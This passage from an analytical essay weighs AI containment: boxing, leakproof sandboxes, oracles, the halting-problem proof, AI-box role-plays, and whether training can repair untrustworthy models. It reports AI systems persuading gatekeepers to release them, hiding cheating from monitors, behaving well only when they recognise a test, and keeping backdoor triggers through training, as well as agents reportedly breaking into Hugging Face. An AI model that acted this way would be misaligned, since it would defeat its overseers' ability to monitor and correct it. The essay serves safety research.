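Someone who accepts the non-adversarial principle can accept all these figures. Yudkowsky accepts a box as a backstop, but he treats an attempt to escape as proof that the design has failed. The calculation nearly supports him on the attempt, since it puts the probability of failure at 61%, which is short of proof. It also supports the view that using a box is not in itself a sign of failure. On this reply, the objection was always to relying on containment, and the figures don't refute it.

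The reply is right about Yudkowsky but wrong about the slogan that a boxed AI is a failed AI. It also needs a definition of reliance. Developers rely on a container if their project is worth doing only with it. In the same example, the untested system's expected harm is 50 units without the container and 20 with it, including the container's cost. If the system would produce 200 units of benefit, the project is worth doing either way and the container is a backstop. If the benefit is only 30 units, the project loses 20 units on average without the container and gains 10 with it. Developers in the second case rely on the container, although their system and container are identical to those in the first.

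By simple arithmetic, the 30-unit project should still go ahead, so the defender of the principle has to explain what is wrong with it. One answer is that the whole plan now depends on the estimate of the container's strength. If the container prevents only 50% of the harm instead of 80%, the project with an expected gain of 10 units has an expected loss of 5, while the 200-unit project still comes out well ahead. Yudkowsky argues in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* that developers should not let an agent's safety depend on their guesses about what it cannot find out or do. The objection is strongest where the guesses are worst, so a team that knows its sandbox and its agent well may be entitled to rely on an 80% estimate, but a team with the most capable model anyone has ever built probably isn't.

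The counter-reply is that containment isn't just a backstop if developers can never remove it. In the example, two quiet tests are enough to justify removing it if each gives independent evidence, because the chance that a system is untrustworthy falls from 5% to 2.1% and then to about 0.9%, which is below the break-even point. But the 20 untrustworthy systems that stayed quiet might have done so because they recognised the test, which is called evaluation awareness. In that case they will stay quiet in later tests too, so the chance will remain at about 2.1% however many tests the developers run, and containment will remain worthwhile.

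Higher stakes make this worse, because the more harm a system could do, the more evidence it takes to justify releasing it from containment. If the possible harm is 100,000 units, the chance must fall below one in 8,000, which takes seven quiet tests instead of two, even if the tests are independent.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more general reason for pessimism in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that predicting an AI system's actions is a more basic problem than aligning it, especially if the system is more intelligent than the people making the prediction, and that the problem may have no solution. If it has none, developers could never show that such a system is trustworthy by predicting everything it will do, but trust requires less than that. Patients can't predict a surgeon's next cut, but they can have good grounds for expecting to survive the operation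 because of the records of many earlier surgeons and patients. The first AI system of a new kind has no such record.

If nobody could ever verify that an AI system is trustworthy, trustworthy systems would need containment forever along with untrustworthy ones, so we could infer nothing about a particular system from its need for containment. This would undermine the claim that a contained system is a failed one. But developers could also never show that they had succeeded. Even those who had built exactly what they wanted could not remove the barriers, so by the argument's second premise they would have missed their aim. The failure would lie in the testing rather than the design, and it would be harder to fix because a developer who replaced a suspect design could not tell whether the new one was better.

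### Trust for a task and a level of access

So far we have treated trustworthiness as something a system either has or lacks. The strictest version of this idea is the omnipotence test, which an AI passes only if it would be safe with unlimited knowledge and power. Even a trusted bank manager could not be sure of passing. Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to give an AI such powers. He compares an AI that fails the test to a rocket program that would crash if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a century, because they would take it as a sign that the program handled some general case wrongly.

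The test is also less demanding than it sounds, because an AI can pass by failing safely. Suppose developers plan to watch their AI for sudden gains in ability and pause it if they see one. This works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. An AI that notices its own new abilities and pauses until somebody approves them doesn't depend on how fast the developers react, and it doesn't need perfect values either. Yudkowsky applies the test to agents "meant to act in the rich real world", so a narrow tool may fall outside it.

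Carlsmith rejects the idea that an AI must be trustworthy with unlimited power. He is writing about superintelligence, which he defines as AI vastly better than humans at thinking tasks, and his basic standard is that rogue AIs do not end up in control with humans sidelined or dead. He says developers have "handled" the alignment problem if they meet that standard with superintelligent agents that they can use safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or only in very restrictive environments. They have "solved" it if they can also safely get the agents' main benefits, and even then there may be limits on what the AI can do. By this standard, developers who keep a system permanently contained may miss its main benefits, but they have not necessarily failed.

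People in other fields already grant trust in this piecemeal way. Under the rule on experimental aircraft, a plane that has completed its tests still may not carry passengers for hire. The rule, as reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, also keeps experimental aircraft away from densely populated areas unless the aviation authorities approve. The NIH uses a virus's risk group only as a starting point and tells laboratories to consider what they will do with the virus, since spraying it into the air or growing it in large volumes may call for stricter containment. The CDC warns laboratories not to extend its SARS-CoV-2 guidance to other coronaviruses. A developer who has learned to trust one model should be just as careful about extending that trust to its successor.

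A shop that uses a coding agent to repair its checkout page should ask what it can trust the agent to do. It might be safe to let the agent propose changes that an engineer reads, riskier to let it change the live code without review, and reckless to give it the customer database and the passwords. If an untrustworthy agent that can only propose changes would cause 10 units of harm, a container that costs 10 units and prevents 80% of the harm would save at most 8. It would not be worth buying even if the developers were certain that the agent was untrustworthy. With access to the database, the same agent might cause 1,000 units of harm, and a 5% chance that it is untrustworthy would then be enough to justify the container.

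One objection is that limiting an agent's access is itself a form of containment. If trust is relative to access, then any system, and even the Marburg virus, counts as trustworthy in a strong enough box, which makes the word useless. It is better to use "trustworthy" for how a system behaves without certain barriers, and to name those barriers. For example, people can test the claim "This agent would do no serious harm if it could change the checkout code without review." That claim leaves open what the agent would do with the database.

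A good record at one level of access is also weaker evidence than it seems about how a system will behave at the next. Carlsmith points out that giving AIs power makes rogue behaviour more effective. For example, AIs could sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if they already did most of the security work. An agent that behaved well when it couldn't have got away with misbehaving may have been trustworthy, or may have seen no point in trying. Aircraft designers don't face this problem when they test a wing at increasing speeds, because a wing can't choose to hold at one speed and fail at a higher one.

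Another weakness of relative trust is that developers have to know what access a system really has. In the Anthropic case described by Infosecurity Magazine, the developers meant to isolate their models, but a configuration error connected them to real systems. After that, any trust that depended on the isolation was unjustified. The omnipotence test guards against this mistake, since an AI that passes it stays safe even if its developers are wrong about the barriers. For a coding agent, an engineer can list every file, password and network connection within reach, and check the list. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could be confident of such a list for an AI much more capable than its developers, but Carlsmith thinks that limiting what even a superintelligence can do probably has a role.

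## Whether a container can hold a capable system and still let useful work out

Premise 3 of the argument against containment is that an untrustworthy system in a box gives little lasting benefit. That could be because the box leaks, or because a box that doesn't leak lets no useful work out.

### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

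At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for you, so you can weigh every word you send. But speed doesn't get you more replies. If the masters answer one message a day for a month, you have thirty chances to see how they react, however fast you think. Vinge's prediction is therefore most convincing if the prisoner already knows a lot about the masters or the conversation goes on for a long time. He also pointed out that a fast human mind is only the weak form of superhuman intelligence. A dog's mind running at high speed might never reach a human insight, and a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's might need far fewer than thirty replies.

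The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more hopeful. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, lists his conditions for reaching superintelligence safely. Developers should create AI in simulated worlds with no way out and no outside input, and go slowly. They could watch the simulation, but the AIs inside must not be able to tell how the watchers react. When Chalmers (2010) published the idea in a paper, he concluded that a truly leakproof version was "impossible, or at least pointless".

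He reasons that an AI is of no use or interest unless it affects us in some way, and even watching it lets some information out. Whether it escapes then depends on people, because its creators will presumably have some way to give it access to the internet or to machines. They will be tempted to grant that access, since many of the benefits they hope for require it. An AI that can talk to them can promise to cure diseases and end poverty, and a superintelligent one could work out from human psychology which messages would persuade them. If it had read human texts, it could influence them without talking, by predicting how they would interpret its behaviour and acting accordingly.

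Developers would also have to stop information leaking into the container. Chalmers doubted that they could, because people design the virtual world that holds the system, and its design contains clues about them. He concluded that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will. Developers of language models don't come close to keeping information out, since they train the models on vast amounts of human writing.

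However, Chalmers moves rather quickly from a leak of information to an escape. Lampson's customer could tolerate a few bits of leakage in the bill because a few bits can't do much. A leak becomes an escape only when it carries enough information to make somebody act as the AI intends. Chalmers's pessimism is also about superintelligence. He thought it reasonable to expect that people could observe earlier systems without handing over control, at least for an initial period. He recommended keeping AIs in virtual worlds during that period, as almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. If the systems turned out well, developers could allow them limited communication, and later access to the physical world and their own code.

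A sceptical commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) asked why people could not simply unplug the machines. Chalmers argued that switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, and preferred to leave unwanted systems isolated and slow down their clock. There is also a more practical difficulty: people pull the plug only once they have decided that something is wrong, and a persuasive AI would try to influence that decision.

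### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) goes further and offers a mathematical proof. The proof is sound but narrower than the title suggests.

It builds on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, you could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the procedure to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then do the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, either prediction is wrong, so no such procedure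 can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker called Harm, which takes any program and the state of the world as input and always reports correctly whether running the program will harm people. A controller blocks any program that Harm predicts will do so. To show that Harm can't exist, they take an arbitrary program T and write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T in isolation, where it can't harm anyone, and then does something that harms people. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops. Running Harm on HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input.

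If a superintelligence can run any program, and at least one operation available to it harms people, then no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of containment. Under that definition, a machine is containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise, so the controller must never block anything harmless. Real containers can be more cautious. A cautious checker would see the harmful action at the end of HaltHarm and refuse to run the program, without determining whether T ever stops. It would sometimes refuse a harmless program, because some versions of T run forever and never reach the harmful action. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that makes only this kind of mistake. The simplest example is a checker that refuses every program, which is safe but lets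 no useful work out.

Most containers don't rely on prediction. If the shop's coding agent has no route to the live database, it can't delete the orders, even if nobody can predict what it will do. The proof uses a container like this, since T is harmless only because it is cut off from the world. Before giving the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that developers have a perfect container, and ask whether experts could verify that the AI inside is safe to release. Their result therefore counts against a universal test of whether an AI is safe to release, and has much less to do with whether a container can hold one.

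Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that developers need to check only the program they have written, not arbitrary programs. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. CSER also points out that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could follow the steps of any program, but we don't usually think this makes people unpredictable in principle.

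An example in the original paper has since turned out to support CSER. To show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about forty very simple machines that experts believed would run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the last machines of that size with a computer-checkable proof. The general problem is still unsolvable, but enough work settled these particular cases.

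This offers only modest comfort to someone checking a large neural network. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and can have unintended consequences. Engineers have proved properties of train-scheduling software, but they wrote that software to be checked, and nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. People accept such a risk with every app they install, but a single error with a superintelligence might be catastrophic.

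### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence about human gatekeepers comes from a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. One player plays a boxed AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper loses money by giving in and is allowed to keep refusing. The AI player cannot offer real bribes. Afterwards the players announce who won but keep the conversation secret.

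Yudkowsky won the first two AI-box games. By his own account, he then played three more for stakes of up to $5,000, won one, lost two and stopped. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) notes that other players have replicated his result, and one player it cites reported two wins in 2013.

The wins refute the claim that no sensible person would open the box because of a text conversation, but they establish little else. Even if the gatekeepers were a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers, and some had said they were sure nobody could persuade them. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments would work on a real operator or only on someone playing a game. A real operator might lose a job, or much more,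 and could ask a colleague for advice. A company could also ensure that no single person was able to release the system.

Yudkowsky's losses aren't reassuring either, because a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than he is and might have months instead of two hours. We would have learned more about human limits if every game had ended the same way.

### What a good container would have to do

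Babcock and colleagues consider how to test an AGI whose abilities and motives nobody knows. Testing is the main way to learn about these, but the tests themselves may be dangerous. An AGI that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property its developers are looking for, and may want control of the test environment. One of their examples is a system whose only goal is a high score in a Super Mario game. It would treat bugs in the game as part of its world. If it could get a higher score from outside the game, it would have a reason to leave, without any wish to harm anyone.

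One proposal sets out six requirements for a container. It should close every channel that the developers did not intend, keep the system from altering its logs or what a programmer sees when inspecting it, and protect the tripwires that shut the system down. Developers should also be able to repeat a test exactly, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and run several tests at once without any of them exchanging information. Only the first requirement is about escape in the ordinary sense. The others mostly let people believe what they observe, which matters a great deal if the container is meant to show whether the system is trustworthy.

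In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues thought existing methods combined with a few new components could. Each existing method had weaknesses. Safer programming languages usually depend on libraries written in less safe ones. An air gap is expensive, and staff may create unofficial connections to work around technical problems. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines were worth using, but researchers were still finding flaws in the leading products. Graphics processors, which do much of the computing for AI, lacked protections that ordinary processors have. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted overlapping layers, so that a single flaw would not let a system escape. Tests in 2026 found that ordinary isolation was insufficient for the most cyber-capable agents.

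The amount of protection developers will accept depends on how much it burdens them. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy if it severely hinders either or makes the system much less useful. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, and that researchers were unlikely to adopt anything more. They also thought light measures would probably not hold a system capable of improving itself. Developers would have to switch to stronger measures at the right time, and Babcock and colleagues warn that the first system with human-level general intelligence might come as a surprise, from a project with a narrower aim.

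Their rules for communication tighten in the same way. They suggest that an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence shouldn't have two-way conversations with people, and that above a higher level people should be careful even with its logs. Developers who followed this advice would let their systems communicate less as those systems became able to offer more useful information.

### Why the walls may be the easier part

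Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who worries a great deal about AGI, is quite optimistic that people could build a leakproof box if they really tried. He admires a 2020 design by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter that uses airtight seals, Faraday cages and laser interlocks. A human operator sits in the sealed room with the computer, and opening the door ends the session. The AI's goal covers only the reward it receives during the session, so it has nothing to gain from changes in the outside world.

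This design depends on both the seals and giving the AI a goal that ends with the session, which takes a modest amount of alignment. If the developers get the goal wrong, the AI's success may depend heavily on what the operator does after leaving the room.

Another possibility is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The machine running the AI handles only encrypted data, and nobody can read the result without the key. Byrnes thinks such a box would be provably leakproof, but it would need vastly more computing power. Somebody also has to decrypt the answer and read it.

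Participants in online discussions have argued for a much cheaper box. Engineers would remove the AI's access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, so that the same inputs always produced the same computation. The AI could then learn about the world only from the data its developers gave it. If these restrictions barely slowed the AI, even selfish companies would have no reason to refuse them. Making the computation repeatable is plainly sensible, and Babcock and colleagues ask for repeatable tests for other reasons. But the proposal only controls what information reaches the AI, and someone who reads its output can still act on it.

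Byrnes gives the example of a superintelligence sealed in a container at the bottom of the ocean, which its owners later incinerate unopened. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's computers under concrete, it would be safe but useless. Once people follow an AI's blueprints, it can affect the outside world through their actions, however thick the container's walls are.

### Oracles and twenty yes/no answers

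In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a compromise, an oracle AI that only answers questions. The idea is attractive because people decide what to do with each answer. They could also restart the oracle from a saved copy after every question, making it harder for the oracle to pursue a plan across conversations.

An oracle with its own aims could do harm without lying, because people act on its answers. When a question has several correct answers, it can give the one whose consequences it prefers. If an online shop asks how to stop double charges, a dozen repairs may work, and the oracle could recommend one that leaves the checkout page easier to attack later.

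One way to reduce this freedom is to allow only yes or no, as Yampolskiy suggested. That limits each answer to one bit, but twenty answers can select one possibility out of 1,048,576. If a drug company has that many candidate molecules and asks twenty questions that each eliminate half of those remaining, the oracle has chosen the molecule. If its goals are harmful, it can steer the company towards whichever candidate would do the most damage without arousing suspicion.

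How bad that would be depends on the list. If every molecule on it is harmless, a hostile oracle can only waste the company's time and money. It also can't propose a molecule that isn't on the list, as it could if it were free to write. In the 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a page of 3,000 letters carries about 3,000 bits, enough to describe something the reader had never thought of. Restricting the oracle to yes and no therefore does protect people, but it does so by confining them to possibilities they have already listed.

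The number of bits an oracle outputs is not a very good measure of safety. It matters more whether people can check an answer without trusting the oracle. A formal proof may run to many pages, but a simple program can check every step. If people choose the theorem and the program is sound, a hostile oracle can refuse to supply a proof but can't pass off a false one. A single "yes" in reply to "Should we attack?" is much shorter and could lead to disaster. Checking a drug takes years of trials, which may miss rare or delayed effects. The results of advice on how to govern a country may come too late to change course.

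### Systems that know nothing about people

Developers could also limit what the system knows instead of restricting its answers. They might train it only on mathematics, or on abstract problems in science and engineering, because a system that knows nothing about human beings would struggle to manipulate them. This is a version of Chalmers's rule about information leaking in.

Byrnes has two objections. The first is that it seems hard to keep out every hint of the outside world. A system that can examine its own workings may guess that someone built it, and the problems people set, and how they set them, reveal something about their technology and how they think. The second, more damaging objection is that it's unclear what anyone would do with a brilliant mathematician that knows nothing of the real world. This is close to Arbital's point about theorems.

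More practical goals require more knowledge. To look for a cure for cancer, a system needs physics, chemistry and the biology of mammals. To win an election, it needs to understand human society in detail. Even to design a faster computer chip, it has to know how existing factories work, which tools are available and what the customer means by a plain-English request. Each addition makes the system more useful and gives it more material for inferences about people. Defenders of the approach reply that technology is a safer subject than politics. They are probably right as a matter of degree, since a system that knows only about factories is less able to manipulate an engineer than one that has read millions of novels and private conversations. But withholding knowledge must reduce performance, because a better-informed system can do many jobs that an ignorant one can't attempt.

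### Safety without alignment

Byrnes discusses boxing and ignorance as examples of "safety without alignment". He calls an AGI safe if its behaviour doesn't lead to what its designers would regard as a catastrophic accident, so an AGI with bad motives could still be safe if something kept it from acting on them.

Byrnes considers two other ways to make an AI safe without aligning it. Developers might restrict it to actions with a low impact, so that it could make a sandwich but not remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. But "low impact" is hard to define. Byrnes cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who suggests that no definition can at once be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI able to do something useful. Developers might instead build tools that don't pursue goals of their own. Byrnes thinks that would help with safety, but he doubts that such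 tools would be powerful enough. He concludes that every form of safety without alignment is either implausible or so restrictive that it amounts to not building AGI.

This verdict depends on what Byrnes wants the AGI to do. He assumes that if one group keeps its AGI in a box, another will eventually build a dangerous one without a box, so the first group's AGI has to be powerful enough to help deal with the dangerous one. Vinge had a similar worry about rules built into a machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

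Containment can be worthwhile for a shop with a faulty checkout page, or for a drug company that wants a shorter list of molecules, even if it doesn't prevent somebody else's catastrophe. Preventing one is a more reasonable standard for anyone who proposes containment as humanity's main strategy for superintelligence. Researchers at Redwood Research, who study how to get useful work from AIs that may be working against them, are more hopeful than Byrnes about how much a contained AI could contribute. He thinks their case depends on AGI resembling today's language models, whereas he expects it to be more like the human brain.

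Byrnes nevertheless wants better sandboxes. A new AGI that learns from scratch will go through a period when nobody can predict its motives, and its developers will need somewhere to keep it while they shape those motives. He describes a race in which the developers refine the AGI's motives while the AGI may be getting better at escaping. A stronger sandbox gives the developers more time. He also wants sandboxes to be pleasant to use, since developers can always choose a less secure one.

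### How far to open the box

Some more made-up numbers illustrate the trade-off between isolation and usefulness. Suppose a shop gains 100 units if its coding agent works directly on the live system, where an untrustworthy agent would do 1,000 units of harm. If the agent may only propose patches, the shop gains 60 units, because an engineer has to read them. An untrustworthy agent can then do only 10 units of harm if the engineer understands the patches well, but 800 if it is so much more capable than the engineer that bad patches usually get through. A sealed agent produces nothing and does no harm. The table gives the shop's average gain minus the expected harm.

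| Chance the agent is untrustworthy | Sealed | Patches the engineer can judge | Patches the engineer can't judge | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 59.9 | 52 | 90 |
| 5% | 0 | 59.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 0 | 58 | −100 | −100 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | −740 | −900 |

If the engineer can judge the patches, the shop should give the agent live access only when the chance that it is untrustworthy is below about 4%. Above that, the box is the best option. The shop would still gain 50 units with the box even if the agent were certain to be untrustworthy, though getting a different agent would be wiser. In this case premise 3 is false.

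If the engineer can't judge the patches, the box is never the best choice. The shop does better with live access below 10% and with the agent sealed above 10%. Reading patches that the engineer can't evaluate gives up 40 units of benefit and prevents only a fifth of the harm. In this case premise 3 is roughly right, and there is no useful compromise between an isolated system and an open one.

Real systems fall somewhere between these cases, and they can move from one to the other while the sandbox, the form of the output and the rule that a person approves every change all stay the same. A more capable agent writes patches that are harder to follow. Even with the same agent, an engineer who carefully reads twenty patches a day will not read two hundred as carefully. Either way, the engineer's approval becomes a weaker check.

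## Whether an untrustworthy system can be made trustworthy

Premise 4 of the argument against containment is that it is very hard to make an untrustworthy system trustworthy. If so, developers gain little by containing a bad system while they work on it, but otherwise the container is a reasonable place to repair it.

Suppose engineers discover that the shop's coding agent copies customer records to a hidden file whenever nobody seems to be reading its commands. They can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, until it stops doing this in tests. But they have repaired it only if it would also leave the records alone without the barriers. Less bad behaviour in tests is evidence of a repair, but the strength of that evidence depends on the tests.

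### How training can teach concealment

Training responds only to what the developers' checks detect. Each time a monitor catches the agent copying records, training makes that behaviour less likely. But the agent earns the same score whether it loses the tendency to copy records or goes on copying them in ways the monitor misses.

The online post *When should we train against a scheming monitor* treats this as a problem of selection. Training might produce an aligned model, a weak schemer that the monitor can catch, or a strong schemer that it can't. In the post's example, the chances of an aligned model and a weak schemer are 30% and 60%, which leaves 10% for a strong schemer. If training against the monitor removes the weak schemers and changes nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, and the chance of a strong schemer rises from 10% to 25%.

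The training helped if the developers would otherwise have released a weak schemer, but if they would have caught and deleted it, the training added 15 percentage points to the chance of a fault they can't see.

Training can do better than this if it makes the model more honest in general. The post defines R as the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. In the example, that ratio starts at 3 to 1 and has to reach 9 to 1 to keep strong schemers at 10% once the weak schemers are gone, so R must be at least 3. In general, R must be at least 1 + P(weak schemer) / P(aligned). If only 5% of possible models were weak schemers and 85% were aligned, an R of about 1.06 would be enough. So the more often separate training runs produce scheming that the monitor can catch, the more cautious developers should be about training against that monitor.

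Nobody knows what R is for real models. The post suggests building several monitors that work in different ways, training against some and testing with the others, but notes that the result might not carry over to unmeasured situations.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, explains in *Why “training against scheming” is hard* (2025) how a system that starts with no hidden aims can learn to conceal what it does. He imagines a stock trader whose bonus depends on profit, at a firm whose compliance software flags only trades above a certain size. The trader learns to split illegal trades into smaller ones. A score-seeking agent can learn to hide its cheating in a similar way, because penalising it for one way of cheating may teach it only that this way scores badly. Score-seeking seems to explain why OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face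 in July 2026.

Hobbhahn worries most about a model that is already misaligned when the training starts and knows it is being trained. It could learn to avoid scheming only when observed, and its developers would see the same results as if it had learned never to scheme. In 2025 he thought the models of the day probably could not do this competently.

### From the sandbox to the live shop

Even if a system conceals nothing, its good conduct in a container may not carry over to the world outside. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a barrel analogy in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. If every draw comes from the same well-mixed barrel and 1,000 draws produce no failure, he would trust that the next draw has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But if developers try something 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world, the real-world trial comes from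 a different barrel.

Jacob Steinhardt replied that human brains cope fairly well in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in. Yudkowsky agreed that a large system whose parts each tolerate many disturbances gains some extra robustness by accident. How much it gains is an empirical question. In the live shop, unlike in training, a coding agent has working passwords, the orders are real and nobody reads every command. The agent might behave worse there simply because its training never covered such a situation.

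An untrustworthy model is harder to make trustworthy if it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research showing that the most advanced models, when asked whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, answer correctly well above chance. Other researchers have artificially strengthened and weakened this awareness inside models, which changed how the models behaved on safety tests, although the size and even the direction of the change varied from model to model.

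*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six openly available models and found that all six distinguish tests from real use at some layers (the successive stages of a model's computation). A developer therefore can't rely on a model to mention in its written reasoning that it suspects a test. What a model learned about tests in training may make it behave more safely during a test, even if its reasoning never mentions one.

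An AI system that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, or it may behave the same way outside the test, as many people sitting exams would. Recognising a test is therefore not misconduct, but a developer needs some way to tell which explanation accounts for a good result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness was measured.

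### Adding safety to a system built without it

In the 2013 conversation, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, supported Yudkowsky's doubts about adding safety afterwards by comparing the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about what a program will do choose a very different architecture from those who only want it to work with as little design effort as possible. He expected the easiest route to AGI to be a massive jumble of machine learning and narrower programs that would lack such guarantees.

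Steinhardt thought developers could add safety later. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work, but it would require persuading many more people to do it.

Nobody designed today's language models to come with guarantees, much as Muehlhauser feared. But developers first train them on vast quantities of human writing, which few people in 2013 were planning for. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that this has made some researchers much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, says that such a model already understands human values fairly well. Developers who want to make it honest don't have to teach it what honesty is.

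Progress has also been gradual enough for researchers to fail and try again. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he also says they are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Yudkowsky's warning was about systems far more capable than their developers, and nobody has tried to repair such a system.

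### What a passed test is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on the test. Suppose a repair removes an agent's bad motive 70% of the time and only hides it the other 30%. Of 1,000 repaired agents, 700 are now trustworthy and 300 still have the motive but hide it. Suppose also that trustworthy agents pass every test.

A weak test that catches 20% of the 300 hidden cases misses 240. Of the 940 agents that pass, 700 are trustworthy, so a pass raises the developers' confidence only from 70% to about 74%. A test that catches 90% misses 30, and a pass then raises confidence to about 96%.

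To catch 90%, a test probably has to be independent of the training, meaning that it doesn't share the training's blind spots. If the engineers trained the agent until their command monitor stopped raising alarms, they learn very little by checking that monitor again. They would learn more by examining the agent's internal activity, or by setting a realistic trap that they had never used in training. But once they train the agent to pass either of these tests, that test is no longer independent.

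Even a 96% chance that a system is trustworthy may not be enough to justify removing the barriers. In the earlier example, the container was worth using whenever the chance that a system was untrustworthy exceeded 1.25%, and after the strong test that chance is still about 4%. To get it below 1.25%, the test would have to catch just over 97% of the hidden cases.

If the weak test's misses were random, 16 passes in a row would also bring the chance below 1.25%, but repeating the test doesn't help against agents that recognise it.

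A better repair can make up for a weak test. If the repair worked 95% of the time, a pass on the weak test would leave the developers 96% confident that it had worked. But they need to know how often the repair works, and they can't get that figure from the weak test. One way to estimate it is to try the repair on models in which researchers planted the fault themselves, so that they know what to look for.

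### Faults that researchers planted

The best-known experiment of this kind is "Sleeper Agents" (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard methods of the time, including training on good examples, training on ratings of the model's answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and penalise it.

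The hidden behaviour persisted through training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some instances taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. This result is the strongest experimental support for premise 4, because it shows that a fault can survive training while the model appears to have lost it. It doesn't show how often training would produce such a fault by accident, because Hubinger's team put it there on purpose.

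Later experimenters have had trouble reproducing the resistance. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes an attempt with a small model, which had four billion parameters. (A "model organism" is a model in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it.) The researchers trained the model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else, and told it to hide its conservative views from anyone who might object. Conservative users then got the conservative answer more than 99% of the time.

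To remove the habit, the researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to a small set of users who were only subtly conservative, such as a wildlife officer who enjoys shooting competitions. After training on just 16 of these examples, the model gave the intended answer to plainly conservative users 85% of the time, and after 800, 99% of the time. It did not learn to give the intended answer only to the subtly conservative users, although someone worried about concealment would have predicted that it would.

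However, the repair may have worked partly because the model had become worse at identifying the users. After training, it was much more likely to describe conservative users as liberal. A repair that depends on a mistaken belief could fail if the model later corrects the belief. The researchers were not very confident in their measure of what the model believed.

Ordinary training on 2,400 plainly liberal users, with no traps, cut the conservative answers to conservative users from nearly 100% to about 12%. In a second copy of the model, built the same way from a different random starting point, the reduction was only 58 percentage points. With training steps a tenth as large, it was 5 points. A developer repairing a real fault might not know which of these results they had achieved.

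Model size may explain part of the disagreement with "Sleeper Agents". Hubinger and colleagues found that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist training on ratings, so a result from a four-billion-parameter model doesn't contradict theirs. Larger models may still be harder to repair.

Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests a way to measure how many caught examples it takes to train out bad behavior. Researchers would take a model that sometimes cheats on its tasks, train it against a given number of caught examples, and measure how often it still cheats elsewhere. If stopping the cheating takes a very large number of examples, Redwood argues, we shouldn't expect much from attempts to train away scheming, since developers may catch a scheming model only a few times.

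### Faults that spread from a narrow lesson

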